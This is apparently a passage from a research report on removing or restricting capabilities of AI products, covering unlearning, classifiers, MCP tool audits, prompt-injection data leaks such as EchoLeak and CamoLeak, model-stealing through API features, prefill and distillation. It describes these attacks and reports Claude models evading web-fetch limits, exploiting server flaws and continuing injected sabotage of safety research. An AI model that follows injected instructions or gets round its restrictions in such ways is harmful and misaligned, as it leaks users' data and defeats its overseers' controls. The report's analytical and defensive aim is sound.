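Suppression during training took about 20 times as much retraining to undo as filtering alone, measured by when the model could again predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. It reduced the model's performance on biology only a little more than filtering did. But undoing it still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text in the original training, so an attacker would need little retraining.

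The multiples also vary widely between experiments. In this comparison, filtering tokens took about 1.5 times as much retraining to undo as unlearning did, while Rathi and Radford found a factor of 13 in their larger models. Applying either figure to a commercial system would be unwise, since such a system may be hundreds of times larger.

### Dangerous knowledge and unneeded knowledge

Most of these studies targeted knowledge or skills because they were dangerous or could stand in for something dangerous. None targeted a subject because users had stopped asking about it. Medicine, the target in two of them, must be among the subjects people ask about most.

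The nearest exceptions are programming languages. Roland and colleagues chose Lisp because it is rare compared with mainstream languages, and Proud and Fram weakened models' Perl skills. But a language that is rare in training text may be essential to people who maintain old programs written in it.

Stephen Casper's *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* (2023) contains the idea closest to removal by disuse. Casper, who later co-led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, proposed that an advanced model in a high-stakes setting should know only what its intended application requires. He still allowed for broad models, since many applications need broad knowledge. An image generator, for example, can be useful for almost everything without being able to make fake pornography of real people.

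Casper distinguished a blacklist of what the model should lose from a whitelist of what it should keep. A whitelist does not require anybody to foresee a danger, because a model with only the abilities its job requires may also lack the ones behind failures that nobody thought to test for. Whitelisting applies the rule of least functionality to knowledge. Under both, what to keep depends on purpose rather than frequency of use, since a hospital's model, for example, might need to recognise a disease that its doctors see once in ten years.

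The filtering, routing and unlearning experiments all start by naming a subject to remove, so they test the blacklist and offer only indirect evidence about the whitelist. Some of that evidence is discouraging. If removing one subject makes a model worse at related subjects, removing everything outside a list would probably make it somewhat worse at every listed subject closely related to something removed. The developer of an office assistant could at least try to write such a list, but it is hard to see what the list would leave out for a general chatbot, whose purpose is to answer whatever people ask.

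Casper wanted to remove bad tendencies, such as dishonesty, as well as facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge, because a model learns a given scientific fact from a few documents but needs no special information to be rude or deceptive. They point to earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. One commenter on Casper's proposal similarly said that a model should still understand manipulation well enough to notice when somebody tries it. Another suggested restrictions that a developer could switch on or off for each request, and Roland and colleagues later built roughly that.

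### Blocking requests instead

Anthropic left the knowledge in the weights and restricted who could use it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5, the general version, sends queries on some high-risk topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lifts these safeguards in some areas, and Anthropic offered it first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

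Smaller AI systems called classifiers decide which requests to block. They can miss dangerous requests, and users can sometimes trick them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company therefore set the classifiers to catch some requests that it knew were likely to be harmless, and made this margin for error much larger than at any earlier launch.

Biologists were affected most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked and that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and because blocking the subject let it release the model to everybody else. So a block at the point of use can harm nearby knowledge even more than unlearning did in Diamant and colleagues' tests, although a blocked biologist still gets an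 answer from the weaker model.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure does not separate harmless requests from dangerous ones, and a small group of people could still be blocked almost every time. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's apology for making some safeguards invisible to users. The company had hoped that hidden safeguards would block fewer harmless requests, since attackers would find them harder to probe, but it decided that users should be able to see which safeguards were in place and why.

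*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also defends the arrangement. It argues that without the safeguards, Anthropic would not have released Mythos to the public, so a user who dislikes getting the weaker model 5% of the time should compare that with getting it all the time. This is a fair answer for most users, but not for a biologist who got the weaker model for nearly every question.

A block is much easier to adjust than the model's weights. By Fable 5.1, Anthropic had changed the safeguards to catch fewer harmless requests than at Fable 5's launch, although they still triggered more readily than those on its Opus 5 model. The company had found no evidence of a bypass that it rated as critical. But a block leaves the knowledge in the model, where anyone who gets past the classifiers or steals the weights can use it.

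O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could avoid this by filtering the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, keeping it in a separate database, and connecting the database only for trusted users. Their filtered models could still use information included in their prompts. That is a weakness when anyone can supply the information, but here it would let the models use the database. The developer could then disconnect the database like any other tool.

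## How new features have widened the attack surface of deployed AI products

AI systems have quickly been gaining tools, such as database connections. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted the tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The number rose from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026, a 36-fold increase. The February tools came from 19,388 servers, the programs that offer tools to an agent, so the average server offered about nine. Connecting five average servers would give an agent about 45 tools, slightly more than GitHub built into Copilot.

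The total depends on which servers are counted. Stein began with 73,338 possible servers, mostly from GitHub, and discarded those that no other user had bookmarked, that did not clearly describe their tools, or that turned out to be something else. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) cites a count by the internet-scanning company Censys of more than 21,000 servers open to the public by May 2026, and an earlier study of 67,057 directory entries. These figures measure what developers have made available, not how many tools a typical assistant carries. A server abandoned by its author but left online still adds to Stein's total.

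### Which tools people install

The tools that people install have also become more powerful. Tools that act on outside systems, for example by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% by February 2026. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in about a year.

Stein's figures for the whole period show a large gap between what developers publish and what people download.

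| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyses data | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Acts on outside systems | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose tools of any kind, such as browser control | 14.3% | 45.4% |

A company that removed the least downloaded tools first would therefore tend to remove narrow tools and those that only read or analyse data. It would keep most of the tools that can act, including those that can control a browser or run any code, which is nearly the opposite of what a security reviewer would want.

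It is harder to tell how many of the 177,436 tools go unused. Monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million, even faster than the number of tools, so by this measure the average tool did not become less used. But downloads were concentrated, with servers published by registered companies offering under 5% of the tools and receiving 45 million of the 78 million downloads. About four fifths of the servers had no download record, though people may simply obtain them another way.

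Download counts also cannot show which tools on a busy server are idle. Stein had figures only for whole servers and assumed that each installation meant one use of every tool. An unused mailbox-forwarding tool therefore scores as high as a calendar tool on the same server.

### What audits of MCP servers found

In July 2026 Padilla, an independent security researcher, searched for MCP servers that anyone on the internet could reach and confirmed 640. Padilla tested 414 of them by sending requests and examining the replies, and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Nearly 92% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, a common standard for controlling access that is optional under the MCP specification. Some of those servers may have used another check, and others may offer only public information. Padilla also found 687 tools that could run shell commands without any access controls,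 which is harder to excuse.

Some of the flaws were in parts of the protocol that an inventory of tools would miss, so a company could prune its tools carefully and still leave them open. MCP lets a server deliver a long list one page at a time, and on several servers an attacker could misuse the page marker to reach files outside the intended folder. Another flaw, in the ready-made prompts that a server can supply, let an attacker override the model's instructions.

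Padilla's description of the protocol also suggests that rare use does not protect a tool. A server answers a standard request with a list of all its tools and what they do, so an attacker can find a rarely used tool as easily as a popular one. The specification doesn't require the caller to log in first. *Tool Definitions*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE, describes attackers looking up an agent's tools to judge whether the agent is worth attacking.

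Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed in the third round of measurements, 41.6% had disappeared by the fourth, about three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online quickly and without a security review. It also means tools constantly disappear without anyone weighing their usefulness against their danger, and anyone who relied on one of those servers may have had no warning.

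*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined the code of 2,562 MCP applications to see what they could do, and flagged 613 for threats involving files. This kind of analysis finds the operations a program contains but does not establish whether the program needs them, as a file editor, for example, needs access to files.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 servers for tools that could help steal private data. In the attack, an agent takes in hostile text, reads something private and sends it out. At least one tool on 370 of the servers (27.2%) could perform one of these steps, but only two servers had tools for all three. Most of these servers therefore enable the attack only when a user combines them with others, which multiplies the routes described earlier from tools that read data to tools that send it out. An auditor who approved each server separately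 could miss nearly all of those routes.

Excess permissions can also remain after developers remove the feature that needed them. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns that servers request more permissions as they gain features, and keep all of them when developers deprecate a feature. The catalogue presents this as a common pattern but does not measure it. If it is right, a company that deletes its assistant's mailbox-forwarding tool also has to check the mail account, because the permission to forward may remain and a script or another tool could use it.

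### Replies that leaked data

The best-known flaw in an AI office assistant is EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot searches a user's emails and files to answer questions, and it can put links and images in its replies. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an attacker could steal data by sending the victim a single email. When Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a question, it could follow instructions hidden in it and put private information into a web address in its reply. Loading the address sent the information to the attacker, and the victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft had one filter for injected instructions and another that removed suspicious links, but the attack got past both.

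The security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack and customers did not need to do anything.

EchoLeak is only partly a case of a secondary feature becoming the weak point. The attack entered through email, which the assistant is largely meant to read, and only the step of sending data out depended on how Copilot formatted its replies. The software developer Simon Willison commented that the same kind of leak had already appeared in a dozen products. Willison (2025) blames the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. An assistant that works with email handles the first two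 almost by definition, so the third is usually the easiest for a vendor to remove.

GitHub stopped displaying images in Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers developers' questions about code. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a flaw in the assistant that one of the company's researchers found in June 2025. GitHub lets people put invisible comments in the description of a proposed code change, and the researcher hid instructions in one. Copilot Chat followed them, with access to everything the person asking the question could see. In the demonstration, it leaked the description of an unpatched flaw from a private project.

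The data leaked through images, which Copilot Chat could display in its replies. GitHub had foreseen this danger and allowed images only from its own servers. But those servers also relay images from elsewhere, and the researcher found a way to encode private text in a sequence of approved images. GitHub responded by disabling all images in Copilot Chat on 14 August 2025, as Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* confirms.

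Of these cases, this is the closest to the removal of an obscure interface. Copilot Chat can explain code well in words, so most users probably lost little when GitHub switched off images. But Legit Security gives no figure for how often replies contained images, and GitHub acted because of a demonstrated attack, so the case is not evidence that low use influenced the decision. The researcher had also shown a simpler version of the attack that required the victim to click a link. Switching off images does not by itself prevent that version, although an attack that needs a click is easier to notice and will fail more often.

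The outcome was different when the weak point was the ability to read file names. A chat assistant can stop showing pictures, but a coding assistant that could not read file names would be of little use to a programmer. The security company Tenable found that an attacker could give Copilot Chat instructions through a file name. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* says there will be no fix, because the vendor does not consider the problem a security issue and thinks an existing feature, Workspace Trust, should deal with it. The attack required the victim to approve some actions by mistake.

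Neither Microsoft nor GitHub appears to have published how much people used the features involved. Without those figures, outsiders can judge whether each response blocked the attack route, but not how much users lost as a result.

### Anthropic cuts off the internet in its own tests

In October 2026 Anthropic withdrew a frequently used capability. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of Claude's own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were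 much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

The company then suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, extending a restriction that some already had. Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that the suspension will last until Anthropic's monitoring can reliably detect such behaviour. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, describes the change as a cut to live web access for internal evaluations, so it did not remove customers' web search.

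Live web access is useful for testing almost any agent that will later work online, so removing it has presumably made some tests less realistic. Anthropic accepted that loss because of what its models had done. The decision is evidence that a developer will withdraw a valuable capability when it sees a danger, but it does not support choosing which capabilities to remove by how rarely people use them.

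It also differs from the Copilot cases because the model was not following an attacker's instructions. Reducing the attack surface is meant to give outsiders fewer ways in, but here the developer wanted to limit what its own model could do by mistake or by taking a shortcut. Removing the model's connection can serve both purposes, because the model then cannot send a stolen file or submit a false form.

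The link-shortening case shows why Anthropic might prefer to remove the internet connection entirely. The fetch tool already had limits, but Claude found a service that let it get around them, a real example of the substitution problem described earlier. Cutting off the internet removes the substitutes along with the original capability, but it reduces usefulness much more than limiting the tool does.

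Anthropic had tried supervision first. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But a monitor built to detect escapes could easily miss a model submitting a form on a website it is allowed to visit, because that looks much more like ordinary work than an escape attempt does.

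### Whether more features have meant more danger

AI products have gained features over the same two years in which researchers have reported many more flaws in them. The new features clearly caused some of these flaws. For example, Copilot Chat could not have leaked data through images if its replies couldn't include them. The rise in total reports is much weaker evidence that features cause flaws, because it also depends on how many people are looking.

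More people are probably studying agent security than before, but it is hard to say how many more. Chu's survey of the field includes 31 papers from 2025 and 22 from the first four months of 2026. However, it exempted recent preprints from the 20-citation minimum it set for older ones, and most of the apparent growth disappears without the 26 papers that were included only because of this exemption. The number of records Chu's searches returned before screening is a fairer guide. It rose by about a third, from an average of 24 a month between January 2021 and April 2025 to 32 a month over the following year.

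AI tools have probably increased the number of reports too. Linux maintainers received more bug reports about old network code than they could check because of these tools, although nobody had added features to that code. AI tools also help developers write new software faster. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of the MCP servers created in January 2025 and 62% of those created in February 2026. So AI may be increasing both the number of flaws and the share that people find, and a count of reports cannot separate the two.

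A better measure would come from running the same tests on comparable samples of servers every few months and dividing the number of flaws by the number of tools. The existing audits cannot be combined in this way. They drew their samples from different places, and *Parasites in the Toolchain* counted tools that could play a part in an attack, while Padilla counted weaknesses found in live tests. Padilla's four rounds of measurement all took place within one month, which is too short to show a trend. Padilla has published the testing software, so other researchers could repeat the audit.

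None of these audits compares the flaws in a function with how often people use it, so even a rising number of flaws per tool would not show that rarely used tools are the dangerous ones. A few consider the popularity of a whole server or application, but their results are mixed. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* concludes that users prefer stable, secure applications to risky ones with many features. *Parasites in the Toolchain* found risky tools on several popular servers, each with more than 1,000 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub. By comparison, *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that most of the 6,137 server projects in its collection had no more than 100 stars.

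Stars are given to a whole project, so a server with thousands of them may still have a tool that nobody has called for a year. The browser researchers who blocked web standards one at a time had a count of past vulnerabilities and a measure of need for each function, which these audits lack. To do the same for an AI assistant, a vendor would have to compare how often each tool is called with the flaws researchers have found in it, and record how thoroughly they examined it. Otherwise popular tools might look more dangerous only because more people had tested them, as seems to have happened in the Linux kernel.

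## API functions that AI companies have withdrawn

A company that serves a model through an API can log every request, so it can find out which functions its customers rarely use. OpenAI and Anthropic have both withdrawn or restricted API functions, and their published explanations give some evidence of whether low use was a reason.

### Two OpenAI functions that together revealed part of a model

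A language model chooses each token by scoring every token in its vocabulary, turning the scores into probabilities, and picking one. OpenAI let developers use logit bias to add a number between −100 and 100 to the scores of up to 300 tokens, making the model more or less likely to choose them. Developers could also use log probabilities, or logprobs, to see how likely each of the top five tokens had been.

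Researchers have used logit bias to keep replies within set limits and to imitate the effects of fine-tuning. Some developers also combined it with the function that reports token probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, one developer describes giving certain tokens a bias of 100 so that the reported probabilities would cover only those tokens. A program could use this, for example, to find out how likely a model was to answer "yes" rather than "no".

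Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that a customer could also use the combination to copy part of a model. A model calculates the scores for its whole vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens, from a list of only a few thousand numbers, so the scores follow a pattern. Somebody who collects enough scores can work out the list's length, which gives a rough idea of the model's size, and can then reconstruct the last layer of weights up to a mathematical transformation. The researchers did this to two older OpenAI models for under $20. With OpenAI's agreement, they also found the list's length for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that copying the last layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

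A single layer is not a usable model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning it and no obvious way to learn the others. They were more worried that someone might extend the attack later.

As remedies, they suggested removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing any request that used logit bias and logprobs together. OpenAI had already imposed a similar restriction in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with echo, a function that repeats the prompt in the reply, but still allowed each on its own.

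OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers told them about the attack. Developers in the forum thread worked out that, since 3 March, OpenAI's logit bias had still affected which tokens the model picked but no longer altered the probabilities that the API returned. OpenAI had kept both functions and removed only the interaction between them. Similarly, a company might keep a tool that reads outside content and a tool that sends data, but prevent an agent from using both in one task.

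The attack was still possible after the change. Carlini and colleagues found more expensive methods that did not need both functions, and they estimated that having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. By that estimate, an attack that cost $2,000 before the change would now cost about $20,000, which would deter a hobbyist but probably not a rival company.

The forum thread contains no notice from OpenAI. The developer who started it said their code had worked a month earlier and wondered whether an outdated version of OpenAI's software was to blame. Another developer asked for a workaround, but nobody suggested one. Advance notice would have helped them both, but it could also have led attackers to exploit the security hole before OpenAI closed it. Chrome's long phase-out of XSLT did not have this problem because the flaws were in a library already known to have weaknesses.

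### Prefill

Anthropic has withdrawn more functions than OpenAI did in that case, and it has usually done so by leaving them out of new models.

| Function | Why developers used it | Claude models that dropped it | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | To fix the format of a reply or skip its introduction | Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) and later | Structured outputs, or instructions |
| Temperature, top-p and top-k | To make replies more or less varied | Opus 4.7 (16 April 2026), Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | None named in the release notes |
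| Disabling thinking | To get faster, cheaper replies | Fable 5 (9 June 2026), later Opus 5.5 | A lower effort setting |
| Forcing a tool call | To make sure the model used a tool | Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026), later Opus 5.5 | Instructions, or structured outputs |

Prefill let a developer who wanted JSON data start the model's reply with an opening bracket. Anthropic used to promote prefill in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, which called it a "powerful technique" and also recommended it for keeping Claude in character during role-play.

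Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced the end of prefill in one sentence, without giving a reason, on the day Opus 4.6 came out. A week earlier, Anthropic had finished testing structured outputs, which make the model's reply follow a format the developer specifies. Structured outputs replace the most common technical use of prefill, but they do not help developers who used it for role-play.

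A plausible safety reason for the withdrawal is that an attacker could use prefill to start a harmful reply and let the model finish it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes this weakness but does not say that it led to the withdrawal. It reports that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, is somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, inserted earlier steps in which the model appeared to be sabotaging safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not consider the weakness fully novel or actively dangerous.

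These results came four months after Anthropic withdrew prefill and concern a different model, so they cannot show why Anthropic withdrew it. Anthropic's own main measure also covers a weaker technique, in which the attacker inserts complete earlier replies in the model's voice. The withdrawal applies only to partial replies, which Anthropic considers more powerful. Customers can still send complete replies that Claude did not write, and Anthropic's documentation explains how to include one from another company's model.

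Anthropic kept some of these functions for testing. Its automated audits still prefill replies, and the UK institute's tests relied on private access to the probabilities of certain tokens. Restricting the functions to approved users lets testers look for weaknesses that ordinary customers can no longer exploit as directly.

Customers could keep using prefill on older models until Anthropic retired those models. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 in August 2026, two months after announcing the date, and recommended Opus 5, which does not accept prefill.

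The change also broke programs whose developers may never have meant to use prefill. The API treats an assistant message at the end of a request as the start of a reply, and some programs produced such requests by accident. *Bug*, a report on Google's developer forum, describes sessions in Google's coding tool Antigravity that ran normally for several turns and then failed, after using 130 credits without useful output. The user who posted it suspected that Antigravity had put an assistant message last. In another thread, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a user complained in June that at least 70% of requests failed. A member of a forum for the discussion software Discourse got the same error after moving from Claude 4.5 to 4.6 and asked in *Discourse AI* what it meant.

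This is an example of Hyrum's law. A survey of whether developers needed prefill would probably have missed these programs, but a count of requests ending with an assistant message would have included them. The error was easy to fix for anyone who understood it. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes how Agno, a framework for building agents, began automatically adding a user message whenever a conversation ended with an assistant message. But this fix arrived on 2 April, eight weeks after Opus 4.6, and it prevents the error without restoring prefill.

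### Sampling settings, thinking and forced tools

Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 reject any value other than the default for temperature, top-p and top-k. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens, while top-p and top-k limit how many tokens it chooses among. Developers lower the temperature to make answers more consistent and raise it to get more variety. In its release note for Opus 4.7, Anthropic said only that the model broke compatibility with Opus 4.6 and referred readers to a guide. It stated the restriction for both models in the Opus 4.8 note six weeks later. In August it also removed the settings from the methods for sending messages in its Python library.

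Anthropic gave no reason in its release notes. A security motive is conceivable, because Carlini and colleagues had warned in 2024 that other API settings might leak information about a model.

Anthropic removed the option to disable thinking more gradually. Thinking is the reasoning that Claude produces before it answers, and it adds time and cost. Fable 5 always thinks. Opus 5, released in July, let developers disable thinking except at the two highest levels of effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. Opus 5.5 does not let developers disable thinking at any level. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* recommends lowering the effort level instead and gives no safety reason for the change.

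Anthropic's tests would provide only mixed support for one. The system card includes the results of prompt injection attacks on two older models with thinking on and off. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without Anthropic's additional safeguards.

| Setting | Opus 4.8, on | Opus 4.8, off | Sonnet 4.6, on | Sonnet 4.6, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.0% | 17.4% | 12.7% | 45.3% |
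| Operating a computer | 7.1% | 6.2% | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Browsing the web | 31.5% | 17.8% | 50.7% | 47.3% |

Thinking made both models less vulnerable to attacks in coding, but Opus 4.8 was much more vulnerable with thinking on when it browsed the web. With the updated safeguards Anthropic planned to introduce, browser attacks succeeded in at most about 1% of attempts, with thinking on or off.

Anthropic withdrew forced tool use soon after it withdrew the option to disable thinking. Forced tool use let a developer require the model to call a particular tool, or at least one of those available. Anthropic gave no reason for either change. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, says forced tool use ended because forcing a tool call makes the model skip its thinking and work out the answer inside the tool request. If so, forced calls are incompatible with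 a model that is supposed to think every time, and Anthropic withdrew them as part of a redesign.

Many developers forced a tool call only to get data in a fixed format, which structured outputs also provide. Others needed the model to call the tool. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* gives the example of an electronics shop that wants its assistant to search the help centre before telling a customer whether he can return opened headphones. The developer could force this search on Fable 5, but for Fable 5.1 Anthropic suggests adding a message that tells Claude to search first.

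Instructing a model to call a tool does not guarantee that it will. OpenRouter says that Fable 5.1 follows such instructions reliably, but it gives no figures. If the model occasionally answers without searching, the customer may get the wrong policy. Withdrawing forced calls could therefore make some products slightly less safe, unless their developers check that the search took place and repeat the request if it did not.

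### Preserved thinking

Anthropic did publish a safety reason for preserved thinking, a rule that restricts how customers can edit a conversation. In a conversation with several turns, the customer's program resends the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools, the earlier messages, and Claude's earlier reasoning with each new request. The reasoning comes in units called thinking blocks, which Anthropic encrypts so that the customer can store and return them but cannot read them. Any readable text that accompanies a block is Anthropic's summary of the reasoning.

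According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, users could get around the encryption by editing the conversation before a block of encrypted reasoning, then getting Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. Anthropic calls such editing a common and publicly documented technique for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs without permission. It says that distillers often work on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts, and that the resulting models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping distillers, since they may produce competing models.

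Since Fable 5, Anthropic had used a classifier to decline some requests that tried to extract Claude's reasoning. It kept its classifiers and added a check to the API, which now returns an error if the instructions, the tools or any message before a thinking block has changed since Claude produced that block.

Anthropic introduced the rule in stages, depending on the model and on the date when the customer opened the account.

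| Model | Accounts opened since 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Rule applies | Rule does not apply |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Rule applies | Rule applies |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse there. New customers are also less likely to have software that depends on editing conversations, so starting with them probably affected many distillers and disrupted few other customers. It still disrupted some, because a new customer may run a program that somebody else wrote. Anthropic warned the makers of such programs that their own accounts were probably old, so their users might see the error before they did.

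On older accounts using Fable 5.1, the API recorded each mismatch but did not act on it. Anthropic told those customers that it planned to apply the rule to everyone on future models, and let them turn the check on early to test their software. Recording mismatches resembles a browser's use counter, although it detects a practice that would break instead of calls to a function. Anthropic has not published the counts.

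Customers who need to edit a conversation can have the API drop thinking blocks instead of returning an error. The API then removes the affected thinking block and every later one. Claude answers without that reasoning, so it cannot reveal anything from those blocks. However, it may have to repeat the reasoning, which can greatly increase the amount of text the customer pays for. Anthropic therefore recommends dropping blocks only as a temporary measure. Repeating the failed request does not help, because the mismatch is still there.

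Honest developers' edits were mostly routine. Anthropic thinks compaction is the most common reason for having to change a program. Compaction replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to save space. Anthropic now offers a version of compaction that runs on its own servers and can keep the most recent turns word for word. Developers who used to insert a reminder for one turn and then delete it can instead send a message that expires after that turn. Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, handle all this automatically.

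The rule also affects the defences described earlier that hide a tool until an agent needs it, because they change the list of tools during the conversation, which is one of the edits that now cause an error. Anthropic launched a test version of a separate function in July, before the rule took effect, that adds and removes tools between turns without rewriting the earlier part of the conversation. Developers can use it to keep hiding tools, but they may have to rebuild their software.

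Developers can still remove a prompt injection from a conversation, but Claude now loses the reasoning that followed it. Anthropic's developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, tells developers who delete injected text, secrets or personal data to delete every thinking block after the material first appeared.

Developers also have a financial reason to leave conversations unedited. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens for new input to Fable 5.1, but only $0.25 for unchanged text stored from an earlier request. Rereading a stored conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore costs 2.5 cents, but $1 if an edit at the beginning means the model must process it all again. Some developers would presumably have stopped rewriting conversations for this reason alone.

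OpenRouter told its customers that enforcement depended on which provider handled the request. Some providers already returned the error and others could start at any time, so it advised developers only to add to conversations and never to rely on edits succeeding. OpenRouter does not drop blocks for customers.

Anthropic later also restricted who could use the blocks. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a block works only in the account that produced it or a linked account. This protects private information in transcripts that people share or leak, and makes it harder for distillers to continue from a new account after Anthropic bans the old one. The API ignores blocks from unrelated accounts rather than returning an error.

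### Low use and the missing measurements

Low use is not among the reasons given for these changes. OpenAI changed how logit bias and logprobs interact because of a demonstrated attack, and Anthropic restricted editing because of distillation. Compaction is common, so preserved thinking restricted something many legitimate customers did. Carlini and colleagues thought public demand would make it hard for companies to hide token scores completely. Low use may have influenced the decisions on prefill and sampling settings, but Anthropic published no usage figures and gave no reasons for those decisions.

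In terms of the decision rule given earlier, Anthropic tried to reduce d, the extra value of each use over the best substitute, by building replacements. It did not choose functions with a small number of uses, n. Replacements that work can justify withdrawing even a popular function, but those for forced tool calls and role-play prefill are weaker than the originals.

Anthropic has given short notice for some other functions too. It announced only 29 days in advance that it would remove fast mode, a more expensive option for quicker replies, from Opus 4.7. A request for fast mode on that model now causes an error, whereas on Opus 4.6 it runs at normal speed and price. Falling back to normal speed keeps the customer's program running, but an error makes the change much harder to miss. OpenAI's change to logprobs was easier to miss than an error, because programs continued to run but received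 different numbers.

Neither company has published how much abuse occurred before and after a withdrawal. Carlini and colleagues estimated the cost of an attack but not how many people attempted one, and Anthropic's announcement of preserved thinking contains no figures for distillation. The share of attacks that each change stopped (q in the decision rule) is therefore unknown.

Anthropic could estimate how much preserved thinking reduced distillation, because on Fable 5.1 the rule applied to new accounts but not to older ones. The company could check whether distillation fell more among the new accounts. It would also have to check whether distillers had moved to older accounts or begun training on Claude's ordinary answers, which they can collect without editing anything.

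## How far usage data can show that a capability is unused

Anthropic and OpenAI could have counted almost exactly how many customers used the API functions they withdrew, because API requests are logged. No such record exists for the use of a skill in a model's weights, so developers have to estimate how much it is used.

### Counting tool calls and settings

The company measures the use of an API function by counting the requests that include it, by customer and date. But some software includes a setting in every request even though the developer never chose it, much as some programs sent prefills by accident. Those customers would lose nothing if the company ignored the setting, but returning an error would break their programs.

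Tool calls leave logs too, sometimes on the user's own computer. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI) in their daily work. The logs cover 4,265 sessions and 432,510 tool calls between September 2025 and June 2026. Claude Code called 54 different tools and Codex called 31, but each agent's three most used tools accounted for over 80% of Claude Code's calls and 95% of Codex's. Both agents most often called the tool that runs commands on the computer.

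A count of calls to that tool doesn't show most of what the agents did with it, just as a count of ioctl calls doesn't show most of what programs do with ioctl in Linux. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorted the commands by purpose. The data covered 1,996,558 tool calls from almost 18,000 sessions that open-source programmers had agreed to publish. Commands that handle files made up 12.3% of all calls, network commands such as curl made up 1.6%, and tools from MCP servers that users had installed themselves made up 1.4%.

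The ranking also depends on what is counted. Claude Code can load packaged instructions for a particular job. These loads made up only 0.4% of calls in SWE-chat but occurred in 28% of Claude Code sessions. Another tool, ExitPlanMode, marks the point where the agent has finished planning and is about to start working. It accounted for 0.1% of calls but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupted the agent. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often step in at this point, before the agent has changed any code. A company that removed the least often called tools first would soon remove ExitPlanMode, and its users could lose a convenient moment to correct the agent.

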